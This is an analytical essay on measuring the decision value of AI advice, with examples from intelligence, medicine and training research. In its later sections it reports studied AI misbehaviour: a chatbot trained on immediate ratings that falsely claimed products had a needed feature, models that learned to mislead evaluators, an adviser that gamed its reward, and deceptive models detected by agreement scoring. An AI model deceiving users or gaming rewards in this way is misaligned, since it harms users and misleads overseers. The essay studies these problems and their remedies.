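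The two can differ greatly. Suppose the minister's analysts already catch 80% of attacks and raise false alarms on 10% of quiet days. The table shows what three AIs would be worth to her if the chance of attack is 10% and the mobilisation cost is 2.

| AI | Accuracy | Value alone | Value added to the analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the same reports and always agrees with the analysts | 89% | 1.06 | 0 |
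| As good as the analysts, with independent errors | 89% | 1.06 | 0.29 |
| Catches only 40% of attacks, with independent errors | 85% | 0 | 0.06 |

The least accurate AI is worth more to the decision-maker than the one that repeats her analysts. If the least accurate AI warns of an attack when her analysts don't, her estimate of the chance of attack rises from 2.4% to 9.0%, which is enough to justify mobilising.

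Amin and colleagues give a medical example in which the AI's marginal value is much larger than its value alone. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. A flag from either one raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, while flags from both raise it to 83.1%. If treatment is justified only above 50%, the flags have value only in combination, because one flag is not enough to justify treatment. If the AI instead summarises an X-ray that the doctor has already read, its marginal value is close to zero.

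In these examples, how much the AI helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the person. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that if the AI tends to be wrong where the person is right, and vice versa, a decision-maker can combine their predictions in a way that is guaranteed to improve expected utility.

### Available value and used value

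*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) measures how much information people use by treating their answers as a signal, since any information they use should affect their answers. The paper calculates how well an ideal decision-maker could do if she saw only those answers and knew how often each one occurred with each true state.

They applied this to an experiment by Groh and colleagues on deepfakes, videos that AI has faked or altered. The 5,524 participants watched videos and gave their confidence, from 0 to 100%, that each was fake. They then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. Guo and colleagues scored each answer as one minus the squared error, so answering 70% for a fake video would score 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Always answering 50% would score 0.75.

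In their 2025 analysis, Guo and colleagues set the attainable value at what an ideal decision-maker would gain from everything on record. That included the AI's predictions, people's answers before and after seeing them, and seven features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of this value, people's unaided answers about 15%, and their answers after seeing the AI's predictions about 30%. (The AI was also right about 65% of the time on other videos, but that is a separate figure.)

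Participants who copied the AI's prediction would have given answers carrying 65% of the value. The AI could therefore have raised the share of value in their answers by at least 50 percentage points, but it raised it by only about 15, so people captured at most 30% of the possible gain. Even that figure overstates their use of the AI, because it assumes that an ideal decision-maker interprets their answers. Overconfident people would have scored worse if they had acted on their own stated probabilities.

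The size of the gap also depends on the scoring. Squared error gives equal weight to every threshold at which someone might act, but a real decision usually has one threshold. The gap might be larger or smaller for a website that removes only near-certain fakes.

The video features may help explain what went wrong. In the 2024 analysis, the flickering face was the feature that people used least well and the AI used best. Seeing the AI's prediction only partly made up for people's poor use of it. The prediction was just a number, so participants could not tell whether the AI had noticed something they had missed.

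### Does it help to choose an AI that knows something different?

Guo and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 421 Americans, who each guessed the sale prices of 12 houses and then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's estimates. Participants saw six features of each house, but two of them, the year of remodelling and a rating of the materials and finish, had meaningless labels. One AI used all six features, with some noise added to make it less accurate. The other used only the four that people could understand. The two AIs had almost equal average errors, at 14.3% and 14.5%, but the six-feature AI's estimates contained more information that people lacked.

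The table shows by how many percentage points each AI reduced people's average error:

| Explanation shown with the estimate | Six-feature AI | Four-feature AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| How each feature moved the estimate | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| The same, highlighting where the AI had information people lacked | 6.94 | 5.31 |
| All participants | 6.24 | 5.96 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that an AI with more complementary information improves people's decisions more. Their results support this only for participants who saw the highlighting, since the overall difference between the AIs could easily have arisen by chance. The highlighting seems to have helped people use the six-feature AI, but it added only about one percentage point, even though the task was designed to make the AI's extra information matter.

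They also reanalysed data from 1,088 people who made judgments in four other tasks, again before and after seeing an AI's advice. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the reduction in error as a share of the gain available:

| Task | Gain available from the AI | Reduction in error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 | 12% |
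| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 | 37% |

Judging from only four tasks, how well people use an AI's advice seems to matter about as much as how much useful information the advice contains. Guo and colleagues say that the gain available from the advice predicts how much people improve, and this is true of the art and sarcasm tasks. But people improved about two and a half times as much in the cities task as in the census task, although the available gain was smaller in the cities task.

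For chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues measured only the available value. Each of five AI models could add at least 20% of the attainable value that radiologists' reports had not captured, and the reports also added value to every model. One model was more informative than the others at every threshold tested, so a hospital could choose it without first agreeing on how bad a missed diagnosis is. But the researchers reduced each written report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", so some of what the models appeared to add may have been in the full text.

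*ComplLLM* (2026) trains a language model to find information in text that decision-makers have not used and to explain it to them. Ordinary explanations may not be enough to convey such information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) analysed a task in which the data held a lot of information that people had not used, but the AI's explanations alone conveyed little of it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

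Advice can also do harm if people misjudge how much of it is new. Amin and colleagues show that, for squared error and some similar measures, the improvement a person gets from an AI equals the AI's marginal value minus a penalty for using it badly. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the person would do better without the AI.

They concentrate on correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. The minister can make this mistake with the AI that always agrees with her analysts. If she counts its matching warning as independent confirmation, she will put the chance of attack at 88% when it is still 47%. The error is harmless if mobilising costs 2. If mobilising costs 20, she should do it only when the chance of attack is above 67%, so the error will lead her to mobilise when she shouldn't and raise her average cost from 3 to 4.

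Their general model imagines a large pool of small, independent clues about some quantity. The person and the AI each average the clues they have. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and a source's precision, one divided by the variance of its error, grows with the number of clues behind it. Let p, k and a be the precision of the prior, the person's information and the AI's output. A person who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

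1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + k + a

compared with 1/(p + k) without the AI. The AI therefore improves her judgment only if

a > (p + k)(2λ − 1)

If less than half of the AI's clues are ones she already has, the right-hand side is negative and even a weak AI helps. With more overlap, a weak AI does harm until it becomes precise enough to pass the threshold. The table gives expected squared errors for an overlap of 0.7, when the prior and the person's information each have a precision of 1 and the threshold is 0.8:

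| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Both, used ideally | Both, overlap ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.489 | 0.514 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.459 | 0.489 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.416 | 0.464 |

The weakest AI makes her decisions worse, the middle one helps her decide better than either would alone, and the strongest decides better alone than with her. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AIs keep improving and people keep using them in the same way, it will eventually be best to leave the decision to the AI. In this example, though, the strongest AI already has nearly all of her clues, so even ideal teamwork would barely improve on the AI's decisions alone.

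No data support the model, and it assumes that people know how reliable the AI is. It probably doesn't explain most of the deepfake result, because the AI seems to have relied on different features than the participants did, and the model predicts little harm from ignoring a small overlap. A better explanation may be that people could not tell when the AI was right. The model seems to better fit an analyst who reads a set of cables and then asks an AI to assess them.

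### Advice that stops people looking

So far we have assumed that the person's own evidence is fixed. But someone who gets an AI's advice can still order a test, check a source or read further, and the advice affects whether she does. In *Does AI Help or Harm?* (September 2026), Chen, Lin and Huang ask when this effect makes her final decision worse, even if she interprets the advice perfectly.

They define decision quality as the expected payoff of the final action, leaving out what it cost to gather evidence. Let G(μ) be the quality she reaches if she starts from probabilities μ and then gathers whatever evidence she thinks is worth its cost. If the AI's message y moves her from μ₀ to μ_y, the advice changes her decision quality by

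Σ P(y) G(μ_y) − G(μ₀)

Advice never lowers quality if G is convex, meaning that when any starting belief is split into several that average back to it, the average of G over those beliefs is at least G at the original belief. If G is not convex, some advice will lower quality. Chen and colleagues prove that G is always convex when there are only two states. The minister wants to know only whether an attack is coming, so advice can't lower quality in her case, though it might if there were three states.

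In their medical example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient, and not treating is worth 0. The AI identifies every severe case without error and gives no further information about the others. The treatment rates below are recalculated from the model's inputs.

| Patients | Share of patients | Value of treating | Treated without the AI | Treated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10% | +3 | 86% | 100% |
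| Low-risk | 30% | +1 | 44% | 0% |
| Treatment harmful | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |

Without the AI, the doctor runs tests, mainly because finding a severe case is worth so much. The tests also identify many low-risk patients who would benefit a little from treatment. Once the AI has identified the severe cases, the remaining benefit no longer justifies testing, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of the other patients. Decision quality falls 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300. The severe patients do better and nobody receives the harmful treatment, but the low-risk patients lose more than the others gain.

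Whether the AI did harm depends on who bears the cost of the tests. This cost is 0.244 without the AI and zero with it, so the doctor's net payoff rises from 0.120 to 0.300. If the hospital bears both the testing cost and the outcomes, it is better off with the AI. If the tests mostly take the doctor's own effort and the patients bear the outcomes, the patients are worse off on average. The same split occurs in intelligence when the AI saves an analyst the effort of checking sources and a minister acts on the report.

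In another example from Chen and colleagues, an AI draws attention away from three serious categories towards a routine one, and quality falls by only 0.6%. They did not test either example on real people.

### What agencies report about their AI tools

Intelligence agencies have mostly described the benefit of AI as speed. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to be done "much faster". The CIA has used AI to produce an intelligence report without human involvement, and its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI "co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years. *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (Semafor, 2026) describes the benefit as faster analysis of vast amounts of information.

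Saved time has decision value only if it changes what someone can decide. In the earlier example of the raid, waiting for a source was worth 25.5 with a 25% risk that the chance to raid would disappear before the report arrived. If an AI delivered the same report soon enough to cut that risk to 5%, waiting would be worth 32.3, a gain of 6.8 from the saved time. If the commander could not raid until the following week anyway, the saved time would add nothing to the value of that decision. The agency would still save on salaries, but that saving should be counted under the cost of the intelligence.

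Volume is a poor measure of how much AI improves decisions. ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* reports that Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, counts 139 uses of AI at the bureau. That number shows how widely the FBI has adopted AI, but one use that prevents a bad decision could be worth more than all the others. Counts of images or messages processed have the same weakness.

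Some officials want a better measure of the return on AI. ExecutiveGov reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and maps, has a task force called ADROIT to evaluate the return on its AI investments and find duplication. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, a senior NGA official, told a conference in June 2026 that the agency was using AI to trace how its spending connects to its missions. MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports that he also wants AI to compare the demands on the agency with its resources so that leaders can make "risk-based decisions". FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions* reports that Zach Whitman, chief AI officer of the General Services Administration, a civilian agency that helps other federal agencies buy AI, said that a big issue was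 "how do we calculate ROI".

The measured benefit of an AI depends on what its users count as a benefit. In Chen and colleagues' medical example, the average decision became worse with the AI, but two common measures would still look impressive. A hospital that counted time saved would report that the AI had eliminated all testing, and one that counted decisions changed would report that the share of patients treated had dropped from 23% to 10%. Of the usual measures, counting changed decisions comes closest to measuring decision value, but someone still has to establish whether the changes were improvements.

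An agency could repeat the experiments with its own analysts. They would record a probability before and after reading the AI's output, on questions that events will soon settle, such as whether a ship will leave port within a week. Using the thresholds at which officials would act, the agency could then estimate how much the AI had improved their decisions. Chen and colleagues also recommend recording how much checking and searching people do after receiving advice. If analysts with the AI opened far fewer original reports, some of the time the AI saved would be time they used to spend looking for evidence.

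## Can decision value judge an AI output that nobody can check?

The outcome of a decision is often visible even when nobody can check the assessment behind it. A minister may never learn whether an AI was right that a neighbouring general was bluffing, but she will know whether his army crossed the border. Judging an AI by the decisions it supports might therefore show whether it is worth using.

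Calculating decision value requires likelihoods, which come from checked cases. The procedure that Guo and colleagues use to value an AI's predictions takes as input a list of past cases, each with its true state. Amin and colleagues point out that making the best use of an AI requires still more, because the user has to know when she and the AI tend to agree and which of them is more likely to be right when they disagree. Someone who cannot check any of the AI's outputs knows none of this, so she would have to assume that the AI is good before she could calculate that it is valuable.

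### Believed value and true value

Suppose the minister from the mobilisation example believes that an AI has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. She calculates a value of 1.06 and stands down whenever the AI is silent. What she actually gains depends on the AI's real hit rate. The false-alarm rate is 0.1 in every row:

| Real hit rate | Chance of attack after silence | Value she calculates | True value of following the AI | Value if she knew the real rates |
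|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.4 | 6.9% | 1.06 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 0 | 11.0% | 1.06 | −1.18 | 0.18 |

Her calculation gives the same answer in every row, so she cannot use it to detect the mistake. The guarantee against a negative value does not apply, because she is using the wrong likelihoods.

The last column is never lower than the one before it because, as Guo and colleagues note, a misinformed decision-maker cannot expect to do better than a correctly informed one. In the bottom row, the AI warns only on quiet days, so a minister who knew this could treat a warning as proof that no attack was coming. She would stand down after warnings and mobilise the rest of the time, saving 2 on 9% of occasions.

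An error about the false-alarm rate would do less damage. If the hit rate really is 0.8 but the false-alarm rate is 0.3, following the AI is still worth 0.70. The minister most needs to know the hit rate, which is also harder to estimate because attacks are rare.

She would eventually be able to identify the worst AI from outcomes. If it misses every attack and she follows it, there is a 65% chance that an attack will catch her unprepared within ten occasions, for a loss of 30. The AI with a hit rate of 0.4 is harder to identify. The chance of at least one surprise in ten occasions is 46% with that AI and 18% with the good one, so she could not tell from a single surprise which one she had.

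### Borrowing error rates from settled questions

An agency can test an AI on questions that events have settled and assume that it makes errors at similar rates on unsettled questions. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests AI agents on weeks of replayed real events. After each simulated day, a program logs what the agent committed to, what then happened and figures such as the number of false alarms. An agency could keep the same log for an AI that forecasts ship movements and apply the error rates to the AI's forecasts of an invasion.

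The AI's rates on settled questions don't have to carry over exactly. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, its hit rate could fall from 0.8 to about 0.42 before it stopped being worth following. If the hit rate fell to 0.6 and the false-alarm rate rose to 0.3, the AI would still be worth 0.14. The minister only has to judge whether the questions she cares about are so much harder that the AI would no longer be worth following.

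The questions that nobody can check could be much harder than the ones that can be checked. Events quickly settle routine questions, such as whether a ship leaves port this week. The questions that stay open are often about intentions, which people hide and sometimes change. If there is more than about a 47% chance that the AI's record on settled questions is irrelevant to the open ones and that the AI would miss every attack, the minister should ignore it. The same threshold applied to a source that the enemy might control.

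Agencies also replace their AIs often, which makes old records less useful. Amin and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think that the share of an AI's clues that the user already has would stay about the same after a replacement. Suppose an AI has access to 1,000 clues and the agency's analysts already know 300 of them. A weak AI that uses 100 clues picked at random will share about 30% of them with the analysts, and so will a stronger one that uses 500. An agency could therefore measure the overlap once and reuse the figure, as long as the AIs pick clues at random and the new model can't read material that the old one couldn't. The agency would still need to test the new AI's hit rate.

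### Randomising who gets the AI

An agency could instead give the AI to a randomly chosen half of its users and compare what happens to the two halves. Nobody has to know whether any output was true. The comparison also accounts for how people use the AI, because it measures the results of their actions.

Testing the decisions people make with AI advice can rank kinds of advice differently from testing the advice alone. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared physicians who received different kinds of AI advice. Always following the AI's recommended treatment would have produced the best choice less than a third of the time, compared with about 43% for always following its list of options to avoid. But physicians who saw the recommended treatment chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those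 who saw the options to avoid. They may have found it easier to overcome bad advice when it came as a definite recommendation.

No kind of advice led physicians to make significantly different decisions from unaided physicians, so the study doesn't show that the AI helped. The study also needed a standard for the best treatment. An intelligence agency would usually lack a comparable standard and would have to wait for outcomes.

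Asking users whether the AI helped is quicker but can mislead. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared people who got advice from an AI, advice from a person or no advice. On average, people rated the quality of the AI's advice at 3.72 and the human advice at 2.63, but neither kind changed what they did when their choices had real stakes. An agency that relied on these ratings would have bought an AI that didn't change its decisions.

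Waiting for outcomes takes a very large trial if the outcomes are rare. Suppose p is the share of government computer networks that suffer a serious breach each year without the AI, and q is the share with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

networks. If the AI halves the rate, the numbers are roughly as follows:

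| Breaches without the AI | Breaches with the AI | Networks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

In each case, the trial would need about 60 or 70 breaches in total, however rare they are. Collecting that many events is feasible for smuggled cargo or stolen passwords, but no group of allies would wait for 70 invasions to evaluate a warning system, and few would withhold a warning of war from a randomly chosen half of their ministers.

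The agency must also count the cost of precautions, because an AI that raised the alarm every day would probably reduce breaches. Attackers could also distort the comparison by moving from protected networks to unprotected ones. If this changed the breach rate from 1% in both groups to 0.5% in the protected group and 1.5% in the other, the AI would appear to have prevented two-thirds of breaches when it had prevented none.

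### Scoring agreement without an answer key

Economists have designed ways to reward honest answers to questions that nobody can verify. One is Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum of 2004, which favours answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows that this and several other schemes fit a single principle, in which each person's payment depends on the mutual information between her report and another person's. Mutual information measures how much one report helps to predict the other. If there are enough questions, honest reporting is the best strategy whatever the others do. Someone who gives the same answer to every question earns nothing, because her answers don't help to predict anyone else's.

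Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the idea to language models. A small "expert" model estimates the probability that model T will give a certain answer, then estimates it again after seeing model S's answer. The score for S is

log P(T's answer | S's answer) − log P(T's answer)

For example, if S's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, S scores log 3, or about 1.1. The expert doesn't need to have the right answer, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

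In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. They also had an AI judge grade answers directly, but it did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. The agreement scores still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

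These results show that the method can detect a deceptive model among honest ones. In the training experiment, only one of the four models answering questions was told to deceive. The proofs do not cover collusion between models, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge is a difficult open problem. They measured the recovery in accuracy on questions with known answers, so anyone who applies the method to questions whose answers nobody can check is assuming that it will work as well there.

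Models that share errors could defeat the method without colluding. Suppose two sources each have a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and their errors are independent. The mutual information between their reports is about 0.06 bits. Suppose two other sources take their warnings from the same broken sensor, which goes off at random 17% of the time. Their reports always match, so the mutual information is about 0.66 bits, 11 times as much. The minister would pay the second pair far more, although their reports contain no information about attacks.

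AIs do seem to share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted answers. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, together they provide about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. Five small models, each run with two styles of prompt, made up a panel of ten judges. Their ρ was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the three were equivalent to only 1.4 judges.

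Buying AIs from several companies is therefore a weak safeguard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which model was right. The models' confidence may not help either. In a small exploratory sample, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from two companies gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence.

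The minister could lose by misreading such agreement. Two AIs with hit rates of 0.4, like the two weak sources earlier, are together worth 0.45 to her if their errors are independent. But if the second always repeats the first, standing down when both are silent is worth −0.06.

Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing strong and weak models, but the mixture's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. To allow for shared errors, they recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which judges fail on the same examples. In some of their tests, 100 examples with human answers were enough to choose a voting method. An agency would still have to check some outputs, but far fewer than if it verified every one.

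### The price of a check

If checking is unavoidable, an agency can work out how much it is worth. Suppose the minister's AI is equally likely to be the good one, with a hit rate of 0.8, or the one that stays silent before every attack. Without a check, she has to treat it as having a hit rate of 0.4, so it is worth 0 to her. With a test that told her which AI she had, she would follow the good one and use the silent one in reverse, as in the table above. The test is therefore worth

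0.5 × 1.06 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.62

on each occasion. If she expects 50 such occasions and the AI doesn't change, it is worth 31 in total.

The test could be as simple as replaying a past attack, giving the AI only the reports that were available at the time. There is a 40% chance that the AI would give a warning, which would prove that it was the good AI. That proof would be worth 1.06 on each later occasion, so one replay is worth 0.42. Two are worth 0.56 and three are worth 0.61, nearly as much as a perfect test. The AI must not have learned about the attacks in training, since otherwise it could "warn" of them from memory.

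A few replays add a lot of value here because the two possible AIs are so different. Suppose instead that the AI's hit rate is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4. The minister should then follow it without checking, which is worth 0.50, and finding out which AI she has adds only 0.03. A check is worth little if it probably wouldn't change how she uses the AI.

The calculation still needs a prior for the AI being good, and someone has to supply it. But a rough guess can be enough. If p is the chance that the AI is the good one and not the silent one, the test is worth

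0.18 + 0.88p, if p is between 8% and 53%

1.36(1 − p), if p is above 53%

and 3.12p below 8%. If the test costs 0.1 per occasion, she should buy it for any p between about 3% and 93%. Two officials who disagree strongly about the AI could still agree to test it.

She may also be able to check the AI while losing almost nothing. Without the AI, she mobilises every time, so she can keep doing that and write down what the AI would have told her. She would wait ten occasions on average for an attack, and if the AI is good, she gives up the 1.06 she could have saved on each occasion. But she doesn't risk being caught unprepared during the test. This works only if she can still tell that an attack was coming. If mobilising deters the enemy, she will record a quiet day and count a correct warning as a false alarm.

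### Decision value as a training target

An AI developer might also train a model to produce outputs with high decision value. Many developers now use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to get higher ratings. People usually rate an answer before they experience its consequences, so the model can get a high rating by raising false hopes. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which training on users' feedback taught a model to target the users who were easiest to influence, and training on evaluators' ratings taught models to mislead the evaluators.

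Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a remedy they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Before rating advice, the rater sees a simulation of what would happen if the user acted on it. In the main experiment, a chatbot helped customers choose between three products, and only the chatbot could see the products' features. A customer's utility was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product without the required feature. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

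Another language model played the customers and raters during training. With immediate ratings, one chatbot's average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' average utility fell to −0.71, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something unsuitable. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer needed when neither did. With hindsight ratings, the average rating was 0.41, but the average utility rose to 0.18.

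Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users could not tell the difference right after the conversation. An agency that surveys its readers on the day they receive a report could make the same mistake.

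Asking people to think about the future may be an easier way to improve ratings. Participants in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) viewed two models similarly when asked which was best overall, but preferred one when asked about long-term benefit. But they were still predicting the benefit, and a persuasive answer can distort a prediction.

The hindsight method avoids this because the developer can keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The chatbot then gains nothing by exaggerating, because its claims cannot affect the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues found that the simulator didn't have to be very good. When they replaced it with the much smaller model they were training, average utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12.

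But every product in the shop had a list of true features, which settled whether a purchase was suitable. A simulator for the minister would need an accurate probability of attack. Suppose it uses 1% when the true probability is 10%. In the simulation, never mobilising leads to an average loss of 0.3 and always mobilising to a loss of 2, so training would favour an AI that told her never to mobilise. In reality, following that advice would lead to an average loss of 3. The AI would have no incentive to deceive her, but it would have learned the simulator's mistake.

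A simulation also has to run long enough. If each month's results count for 90% as much as the previous month's, stopping after ten months can leave out up to 35% of the total weight. Advice that keeps the peace during those ten months but makes an invasion more likely the following year would look good in such a simulation.

Another gap in *RLHS* is that people who decided not to buy received no information about what they had missed, so they could not mark the chatbot down for talking them out of a good purchase. The utility measure counts this loss, since buying nothing scores 0 and a suitable purchase scores more, but the ratings used in training may not. An intelligence AI trained this way might learn to discourage action whenever nobody would see what the action could have achieved.

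More recent work has also used simulated or predicted consequences in training. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a model against simulated users and describes the simulator as a useful stand-in for real feedback and "not an oracle". The trained model earned the highest long-term reward from the simulator, but that could partly reflect learning what scores well in the simulator rather than with real users. The reward was also based on engagement, which can rise without benefiting the user. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, which makes it easier to see when a model is raising one at the expense of the others.

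Developers will be tempted to reward an AI for something quicker and cheaper to measure than outcomes. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) trained one AI to advise another on financial questions. Each run of the second AI took about four minutes and cost about a dollar, so the researchers rewarded the adviser for matching a teacher's advice, without checking whether the advice led to better answers. In the first training run, the reward rose from 0.57 to 0.74, but the adviser had learned to recommend the same method for almost every question because that method often earned partial credit.

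### Rewarding change and rewarding luck

Another easily measured target is how often the AI changes the decision. Since the minister mobilises by default, an AI can change her decision only by staying silent. The good AI is silent 83% of the time and is worth 1.06. An AI that never warned would change every decision, as long as she trusted it, and would be worth −1. Training that rewarded changed decisions would therefore favour the worse AI. *Does AI Help or Harm?* similarly concludes that making AI advice more informative is not a good enough aim if people then gather less evidence of their own.

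Rewarding the realised saving on each occasion avoids this problem, since the AI that never warns will eventually miss an attack and lose 28. But it may look excellent until then. The good AI does better only when it catches an attack, which happens on 8% of occasions. Over ten occasions, there is a 43% chance that it catches none, in which case the AI that never warns will have saved the minister at least as much. Over 50 occasions, that chance is below 2%.

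Developers who want quick results can easily stop testing too soon. One method in *ReLiveGym* starts three agents at once and drops the weaker ones on the second and seventh days to save money. That may be reasonable for tasks with daily results. But if the minister chose between her two AIs after seven daily decisions, there would be a 56% chance that the one that never warns had done at least as well as the other.

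The developer can reduce the role of luck by scoring the advice on the information available when the AI gave it, as Guo and colleagues do for people's decisions. The AI that never warns would then lose points each time it gave no warning despite strong evidence, whether or not an attack followed. But the developer would again need a record of similar cases to know how strong the evidence was. Without one, the developer has to wait for enough attacks to distinguish skill from luck.
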